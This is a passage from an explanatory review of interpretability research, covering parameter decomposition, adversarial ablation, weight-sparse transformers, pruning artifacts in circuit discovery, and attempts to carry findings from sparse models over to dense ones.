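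A small δ also shows only that the outputs agree. Agreement across a whole region is much stronger evidence than a match on one prompt, and it would catch many memorised shortcuts. But the modular network from the |x| example would pass as a replacement for the entangled one with δ = 0, even though only the modular network computes |x| as an intermediate step. The test is weaker still for an autoencoder, because its only task is to reproduce its input, and Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders can do this fairly well with almost none of the true features.

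## Does taking apart the weights work on language models?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are separate networks, so they may reproduce a layer's activations through computations the model doesn't perform. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the model's own weights into a sum of simple parts and looks for the few that matter on each input. Between January 2025 and April 2026, researchers extended this approach from networks with five inputs to a small but complete language model.

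### Splitting a weight matrix

The parts are *rank-one* matrices, which have the form UVᵀ, where U and V are lists of numbers. Such a part measures how strongly its input points along V, then writes that amount of U. The weight matrix W becomes a sum of parts:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

The sum can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so this method can separate features in superposition, which the Local Interaction Basis could not do. For example, the toy network that represents five features in two dimensions has a matrix with two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. A natural split has five parts, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. If only the first feature is active, the other four parts contribute nothing because their columns are multiplied by zero. Singular vectors would give only two parts, and most features would need both.

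A good decomposition has to meet four demands:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
3. Removing the parts that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

In the later versions of the method, a helper network predicts how important each part is on a given input. This importance, g, runs from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed). The researchers then multiply each part by

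m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The model should give nearly the same output whatever the values of r. Training also penalises the sum of gᵖ over all parts, where p is a positive constant, so the helper network learns to mark as many parts as possible as unneeded.

Rank-one parts are not always simple. The earlier matrix (1, −1) squeezes two unrelated features into one dimension, yet it is a single rank-one part. The 2026 version therefore adds a penalty of f log₂(1 + n) for each part, where n is the number of tokens in a batch that require the part and f is their share of the batch. Suppose each feature is active on 250 of 1,000 tokens, and the two are never active on the same token. The penalty is 0.5 × log₂ 501 = 4.48 for one shared part and 2 × 0.25 × log₂ 251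 = 3.99 for two separate parts, so training favours separate parts.

### Parts that cancel

Suppose a network doubles its input, and a decomposition splits its single weight into 2, 5 and −5, which correctly add up to 2. If a researcher marks the 5 and the −5 as unneeded and removes both, the network still doubles its input, so the decomposition seems correct. If the researcher removes only the −5, the network multiplies its input by 7. The 5 and the −5 correspond to nothing in the network, but removing them together hides this because their effects cancel.

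*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical decomposition with a separate part for every training example, built to give the right output on that example alone. One more part makes the total match the original weights. If a researcher always removes every unneeded part at once, this lookup table reproduces the model perfectly, even though someone could build it without looking inside the model. It fails when parts made for other examples are left in.

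Setting the unneeded parts to random strengths catches large errors like the 5 and −5, but it can miss many small ones. If there were 100 parts of 0.1 and 100 parts of −0.1 alongside the 2, random strengths would typically change the multiplier by only about 0.4, because the parts' contributions would mostly cancel. Removing only the negative parts would raise it by 10.

*Adversarial ablation* searches for such bad combinations. A second optimiser adjusts the strengths of the unneeded parts to make the output as wrong as possible, while training adjusts the decomposition to withstand this. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when the decomposition was trained without this second optimiser, the search could make the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

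However, it would be too strict to require robustness to every possible combination. The small positive and negative contributions might come from real circuits that are inactive on this input but interfere slightly because they share dimensions. An adversary could keep all the positive interference and remove all the negative, although this never happens in the network. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths on a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

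### Results on toy networks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, in which each part could span the whole network. The method estimated each part's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It then kept a preset number of the most important parts and trained them to reproduce the output.

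On the toy model of superposition, the correct parts are the columns of the weight matrix W. With five features in two dimensions, the learned parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with these columns, but only 89% of their length. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94%. The method also needed a lot of computing resources, because every part was as large as the network, and it worked only if the researchers chose its settings carefully.

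In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one parts, random strengths and a learned measure of importance. The similarity rose to 1.000 in both networks, and the lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. They then inserted a matrix that passes its input through unchanged between the two halves of the five-feature network. A transcoder could keep splitting such a matrix into ever narrower features. Their method used only two of its 20 available parts, the minimum for a two-dimensional matrix. The earlier method failed on this modified network.

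Another test used a network with 50 neurons that approximates x + max(x, 0) for each of 100 inputs. Both methods found 100 parts in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each input. In the matrix leading out of the neurons, the first method found about 100 parts, while the second found 50 that always act together as a single block.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the single block is correct and attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. But they were unsure of the right answer beforehand, so the network did not provide independent ground truth for this matrix. Their own method also split the block into roughly one part per input when they made the penalty on importance too strong.

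A commenter on the forum post *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* objected that this network does not really compute in superposition. The commenter also argued that its interference behaves differently from interference in real models, because training never adjusts the matrices that cause it. Braun and colleagues had also suspected that the network might not depend on rare inputs the way superposition does, so they called its task "compressed computation". The test shows that the method can separate functions that share neurons, but it may be weak evidence about superposition in language models.

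### From toy transformers to GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. Its first test case was a two-layer transformer that had to find an earlier copy of a special token and predict the token that came after it. The first layer marks the token that follows the special one, and the second layer finds the mark and copies the token.

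The decomposition recovered both steps. It needed one part in each attention matrix, except the matrix that carries the copied token's identity, which needed 11. Its attention patterns closely matched the original model's in the second layer (divergence 0.002) but matched less well in the first (0.385). Similar outputs therefore did not guarantee that every step was the same.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Of the 96 active parts, two in the first MLP layer responded only to Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing these parts made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link in only one direction.

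Training on only two sentences, however, does little to constrain what the parts do on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran a similar decomposition on two lines of code. The decomposition reproduced the model's output on both lines, but removing any of its parts had large side effects on other text.

### A complete language model

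For their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. This research model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings, and is far smaller than any production model. The team split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices using *adversarial parameter decomposition*, which is the stochastic method plus the adversary and the penalty on frequently used parts.

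The decomposition had 38,912 parts available and used 9,972 of them. On average, a token needed 205 of those, or about 2%. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts left on. The last column gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Parts left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
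| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed parts, the model gives the correct token about 20% less probability than the original does, so the "unneeded" parts must together help the model predict. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result of 10% for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder, although the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

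The gap was bigger when the adversary searched for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of these parts can completely change the output, so the decomposition is only partly faithful, even though the parts come from the model's own weights.

### Comparison with transcoders

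Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition of the model's four MLPs with transcoders that replaced the same layers. The decomposition predicted text better at the same sparsity, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or total active weights. But they had trained the decomposition on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output. The advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective, though the decomposition held up better than the transcoders when scored on an objective it had not been trained on.

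The parts were also interpretable. In one test, researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as layer-by-layer transcoders.

The clearest advantage over transcoders was less feature splitting. As the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Splitting a part into narrow copies doesn't help here because the copies marked as unneeded may stay on, and together they would make the output too large.

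### One computation in several attention heads

Researchers can also apply parameter decomposition to attention, which transcoder circuit diagrams leave largely unexplained. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. The decomposition splits the query and key matrices into parts that can span all the heads in a layer.

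In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the preceding token. Trott's method of measuring heads one at a time would identify it as the 1-back head. But the decomposition found that this behaviour is produced in several heads by one query part, active on 97% of tokens, and one key part, active on almost 100%. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had given them much attention, while removing any other query part had little effect.

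A more specialised query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key part that responds to "it" and another that responds to words such as "there", and together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there seems". The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These findings suggest that a whole head can be the wrong unit for describing an attention computation. They come mainly from one layer of one small model, so they don't show how often larger models spread a computation in this way.

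### A pronoun, a bracket and an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that preserved this prediction under adversarial ablation and found a set of 150. In one path, attention in the last layer carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost". Another path starts at "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. Removing one part from the gender path made "his" the top prediction.

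When they repeated the search without an adversary, they found a circuit of only six parts, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. That is higher than in the full model, because the circuit leaves out computations that favour other words. Under adversarial ablation, the probability fell below 0.0005 in the six-part circuit, compared with 0.443 in the 150-part circuit.

The six parts carry the main signal, and they also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But a researcher who saw only that circuit would wrongly conclude that nothing else matters. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have this problem, because the searches that found them remove everything outside the circuit in only one way. The adversary may be too strict, though, so some of the other 144 parts may only suppress harmless interference.

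The second case was the text "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" with a probability of 0.547. This circuit had 158 parts. Attention in the second layer brings forward information about the opening bracket, which helps the third layer attend to that bracket more specifically. Removing two MLP parts that favour ">" cut its probability to 0.046. The model still predicted a closing symbol, but it preferred others to ">".

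The researchers tested whether they could change the model's emoticon predictions by editing one of its parts. This part, in the third layer's MLP, is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but usually not on colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces (":o").

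The edit worked, with some side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard way to finetune a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA with 10 training examples caused fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more in other text. With 947 examples, LoRA did better in both places. The researchers had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts dedicated to them. The edit therefore passed the most demanding test of transfer, making a precise change based on an explanation, but only in a single favourable case.

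Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more convincing edit in a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. In Python code, "import numpy as" is usually followed by "np", and "import pandas as" by "pd". They rescaled and swapped the directions written by two pairs of parts, and the model swapped the two abbreviations. Its predictions on most other text barely changed, including where it predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons. Training had not prepared the parts for such swaps. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are easier to edit than general knowledge.

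### Can it reach larger models?

One obstacle is the amount of compute the method needs. Going by its published dimensions, the helper network that predicts importance in the four-layer model has more than 400 million weights, while the matrices it helps to explain have 28 million. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the compute by decomposing only the computations needed for chosen inputs and leaving the rest of each matrix in one large part.

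They used this approach to find the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but failed on other languages. Many of the parts also help process other kinds of text, so removing them all would damage more than the model's knowledge of CSS.

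The developers' forum post announcing the adversarial method, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described it as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), a later paper by another group, gives reason to doubt this. It applied the method to a single matrix in Gemma 2 2B, and the resulting parts scored 0.20 in an odd-one-out test like the one above, the same as guessing. The method ran on this model, which is the weakest test of transfer, but it passed no stronger test.

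Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62. It trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, instead of relying on the model's final output, and ties each part to a feature in the activations. It also worked on a matrix in Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba that is much larger than Gemma 2 2B but far smaller than the leading production models. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers one matrix per model, so the adversarial method might score higher with better settings.

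The rival method scales to larger models by dropping two of the original method's requirements. Cao and colleagues do not require the parts to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, because adding these requirements had mixed or harmful effects. Each part is either on or off. Their parts are more readable, but there is less protection against parts that cancel each other out or memorise. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so the faults researchers found in transcoders may apply here too.

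### Are there parts to find?

The method relies on different inputs needing different parts of the network. A commenter on the announcement worried that the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the developers replied that the method can find parts in constant use, such as the pair that attends to the preceding token. But if a layer had many circuits all active on every token, the method would struggle to separate them.

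Even the circuits it finds are incomplete explanations. The diagrams show how strongly one part affects another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from a diagram alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how parts interact inside the MLPs' nonlinear steps.

If the model has one true set of parts, repeated decompositions should find it. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two full decompositions from different random seeds matched only moderately on the four-layer model. The average cosine similarity between the closest parts was 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for the directions they read. Some disagreement is harmless, because parts that always act together can be divided in many equivalent ways. The targeted decompositions of the two lines of code agreed more closely.

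Bushnaq and colleagues consider parts that meet all four demands strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Few parts are needed per token, which is consistent with a modular model but only weak evidence for one, because training penalised the decomposition for every part it marked as needed.

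## Does training a model to be modular help explain ordinary models?

Researchers who take a trained model apart have to hope that its parts are separable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models whose parts would be easy to separate, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The circuits they found are unusually clear, but they come from small research models that are expensive to train. Their value for explaining ordinary models depends on how much of what was found in these small models also holds in ordinary ones.

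### Training with most weights at zero

A *weight-sparse transformer* is trained so that most of its weights are zero. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They begin with a dense model and gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

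Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. Each MLP neuron in a dense model of that width reads all 2,048 numbers, but in the sparsest models it reads only a handful. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many numbers.

Gao and colleagues trained the models only on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must add to a variable with ".add" if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or with "+=" if it was defined as a string.

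The search for a task's circuit learns an on/off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Switched-off nodes stay at their average activation over the training text. The goal is the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

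Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between two nodes) as circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

However, counting edges favours sparse models. If ten nodes take input from ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model that keeps one weight in ten has about 10. Both circuits would have the same number of nodes to interpret.

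Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both.

### Nine connections that close a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP turns the token for the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

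A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. When the string is about to end, the last token's query matches the key, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type. The model closes the string with a double quotation mark if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

The query seems to be nearly the same whatever the last token is. Gao and colleagues tested this on ordinary code by replacing the query with a constant. This raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so the description is close to the real mechanism but not exact.

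The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges in total, so most of their edges play no part in this task. Only some of the circuit's nodes respond to a single thing across all the training text. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

In the circuit for variable types, the model first copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set or string. It later searches for that name to recover the type. Patching in activations from a paired prompt would miss the copying step, because both prompts use the same variable name, so nodes are held at an average instead.

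### Pruning can build a circuit that the model does not use

In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment with small sparse and dense models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, this time measured by the number of nodes. On one of the three tasks, though, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was modest.

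Drori then asked whether the circuits matched what the full models do. In one ordinary task, the model had to continue a phrase like "when Leo smiled," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In a nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training on English would not teach a model this pattern, yet the pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes.

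The search had created this behaviour instead of isolating an existing one, and Drori found signs of the same problem in the circuits for ordinary tasks. One node responded negatively to female names after pruning, but in the full model it responded positively to male names. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. An attention head in one pronoun circuit spread its attention evenly over the whole phrase, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

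The most serious failure occurred on prompts outside the pruning data. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person named, here "him". In the pruning data, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. If both people are male, the second rule gives "her" instead of "him".

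On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. A researcher who ran the pruning only once could have found a small, readable circuit that wrongly explained how the model works.

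Part of the problem is that transformers rescale their activations to a standard size. Suppose the final activation has length 10, and 1 unit of it points towards the right word. Pruning might reduce these to 2 and 0.5. After rescaling to length 1, the part pointing towards the right word grows from 0.1 to 0.25, even though pruning halved the original signal. When Drori kept the rescaling as it was in the full model, circuits needed many more nodes. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another.

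Drori concludes that these results are evidence of a flaw in the pruning method and reveal little about sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be less affected, but they concede that this is not a full test of faithfulness. Adversarial ablation, which researchers already use in parameter decomposition, would be a stricter test. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method, the 16-fold difference is weak evidence about the circuits the models actually use.

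### Does each weight have a job?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, compare sparse and dense models without searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and show those places to a language model. The language model then writes up to 100 short Python rules as possible descriptions of when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

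To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. The share of the damage that this repairs is

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀).

L₀ is the original loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. A second test restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. The score is the smaller of the recovery in the first test and 1 minus the recovery in the second.

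For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.004. Restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0005, so the recovery is 0.875. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss only to 2.0036, so the second share is 0.1. These give a score of 0.875. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules that succeed by applying almost everywhere.

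They used this procedure on MLP weights from four small research models, sampling only nonzero weights. The last column of the table counts a weight only if its rule held up reliably over ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new sample | Robust over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
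| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same design and training data. Gao and colleagues' model processes Python and Pythia processes varied text, which could affect how easily a short rule describes a weight. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed some pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

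The readable weights could be quite specific. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded mainly to numbers, and several of its nine input weights mattered for numbers of particular lengths, such as one, two or three digits. For another weight, in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that also used up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

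A rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes, and even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights had no robust rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation if we count the zeros as trivially explained. This is true but explains little about how the models work. But their rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so weights that respond to meaning or to distant text would have no robust rule even if they had a clear function.

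The low rates for dense models partly reflect the choice of unit. Rotating the basis of a dense model's residual stream can spread one weight's function over thousands of weights without changing the outputs, just as a rotation can spread a computation over many neurons. The original basis is a more natural choice in a weight-sparse model because rotating it would replace the zero weights with nonzero ones.

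Even a dense matrix with a clean parameter decomposition could fail this test, because each of its entries is the sum of the corresponding entries in all the parts. Single weights in the two dense models also rarely had a large effect, which makes their scores noisier. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that raw weights are the wrong basis for dense models and hope to apply their procedure once someone finds a better one. Their result therefore shows that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but dense models may still have simple parts.

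### Modular wiring without separate functions

Another approach is to reward a network for dividing its wiring into groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and define *clusterability* as

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

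With k clusters of equal size, C is about 1/k for a random matrix and 1 for a matrix with no connections between clusters. The best two clusters found in an ordinary image network gave a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Networks were then trained to minimise the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the size of the reward for a high C, usually with four clusters chosen in advance.

This training made the wiring modular with little loss of performance on simple tasks. A small transformer still solved modular addition completely when every component was fully divided. But the clusters did not specialise more than arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks. In an image network trained this way, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network specialised in similar ways. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model finetuned on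 chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by topic with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse.

The reward reduced the size of circuits in the image network. Circuits in the ordinary version contained 61% more parameters on average. Deleting connections between clusters cannot explain much of this difference, because those connections account for only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. Training seems instead to have reorganised the circuits. Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size only in small image networks, so it is unclear whether the reward would also shrink circuits in language models.

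In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested a less compute-intensive way to make a network sparse, deleting weights after ordinary training. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, then trained it further to recover accuracy. A score for modular wiring, measured against shuffled copies of the same network, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%.

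Zhang then found circuits for 100 of the classes and guarded against the faults Drori had reported. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and rescaling could not amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang also compared circuits only when they matched their models equally well.

The sparse models' wiring was more modular than the dense model's, but their decisions were no simpler. Their circuits had fewer weights, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because weights were missing throughout those models. The circuits contained slightly more nodes, about 15.8% of all nodes compared with 15.0% in the dense model, and overlapped with one another at least as much.

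Zhang's study does not directly test Gao and colleagues' method, because the network's computation had already formed before any weights were removed. Zhang suggests that sparsity may help only if it is present while the computation forms. The study does show that an edge count or a score for modular wiring can improve while the circuits stay just as complicated.

Zhang also found some evidence for circuits in dense models. Zhang deleted 70% of the weights without further training, then restored only the deleted weights that lay inside a class's original dense circuit. This undid 93% of the total damage to the 100 classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For example, accuracy on photographs of American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after the deletion and returned to 92% after the circuit's weights were restored. Circuits found in an ordinary network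 can therefore contain the weights a decision depends on, even though the circuits are large and overlap.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

Weight-sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in these models are scattered. On the H100, a chip widely used for AI, the units for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as everything else on the chip combined. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

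Sparse models can help explain production models only if something learned from them applies to dense ones. In Gao and colleagues' best example, the model must decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. In the sparse model, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A second head detects that the list is nested when this average is high.

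This mechanism should fail on long nested lists with few opening brackets. In a simplified version, each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 in a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 in a nested list with two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list continues to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should classify it as flat.

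Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists caused errors in the full sparse model as well as in the pruned circuit. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error in the full model. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size is, because the researchers used the explanation to predict failures on new inputs.

Long lists also misled ordinary dense models of similar ability. Researchers had used a circuit in a sparse model to find a weakness in dense ones, but they did not check whether the dense models used the same averaging mechanism. Those models might fail on long lists for another reason, such as general difficulty keeping track of distant tokens. They were also small research models, so the result does not show that production models have the same weakness.

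The second way to explain a dense model is to train a sparse model to match it. Gao and colleagues connect the two models with *bridges*, placing one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of maps that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They train the bridges to convert activations accurately. They also train on mixed runs, which begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, with the goal of matching the dense model's predictions.

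They tried this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a node that encodes which kind of quotation mark opened a string. They calculated how its activation would change if a double mark became a single one, converted this change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit was meant to make the model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it ended in "while True", which a colon should follow. It raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

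These edits show that nodes in the sparse model can identify useful directions in the dense one, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Earlier tests showed that an autoencoder can support successful edits without recovering a model's true features. The mixed runs add a constraint because each part of the sparse model has to work with activations from the dense one, but Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. For production models, they suggest saving computation by building bridges only for a narrow and important set of behaviours, such as deception.

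A sparse model can also help indirectly, by providing known parts on which to test other methods. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. This limits activations instead of weights. The sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.61 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons to reach that loss.

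Each neuron adds a known direction to the layer's output, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether other methods recover those directions. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the right number of latents and the right number active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also scored higher with other numbers of active latents and other designs. Even in these favourable conditions, its average was below the 0.8 that counted as recovery in the earlier synthetic test of autoencoders. Many of the directions that transcoders learn from ordinary models are therefore probably only roughly right.

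To study entanglement, they also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer, then measured which neurons in the two layers tended to be active together. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the link to a typical sparse neuron, while it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of the link to a typical dense one. For instance, one dense neuron combined signals for parts of the body, verbs after "they", and expressions of time.

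This demonstration of how a compressed layer can become polysemantic is realistic because the features came from training on language, not from the experimenters. It cannot show that dense layers in production models are compressed versions of sparse ones, because Korznikov and colleagues trained this dense layer to imitate a sparse layer, whereas an ordinary model learns directly from text.

Other researchers add sparsity after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a procedure that makes a trained transformer's attention sparser without increasing its loss. The computation for a task then concentrates in fewer heads and connections, although the researchers warn against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. Because the procedure changes the model, a circuit found afterwards may not have existed in the original model.

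*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original weights. It approximates a dense matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one part like those in parameter decomposition, except that it reads and writes only a few numbers. For a single matrix, the method needs little or no data and no further training.

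It also works on individual matrices in large models. Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, an open Alibaba model, and found circuits with fewer edges than a transcoder gave at the same accuracy. As with Gao and colleagues' circuits, part of this advantage comes from measuring the number of edges, which the method is built to keep low. Replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

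The method worked less well on a whole model. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the approximation errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Finetuning the nonzero weights lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model with as many nonzero weights, trained from scratch on more than 100 times as much text, reached 3.45. But the finetuned weights no longer come directly from GPT-2, so researchers still have to check that an explanation of the sparse version also holds for the original.

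## What has worked on models in public use?

Researchers have had more success reading or changing one property of a production model at a time than reverse-engineering a whole model, which they have not yet done. Working on one property takes only one direction or signal, so the rest of the network can stay unexplained.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

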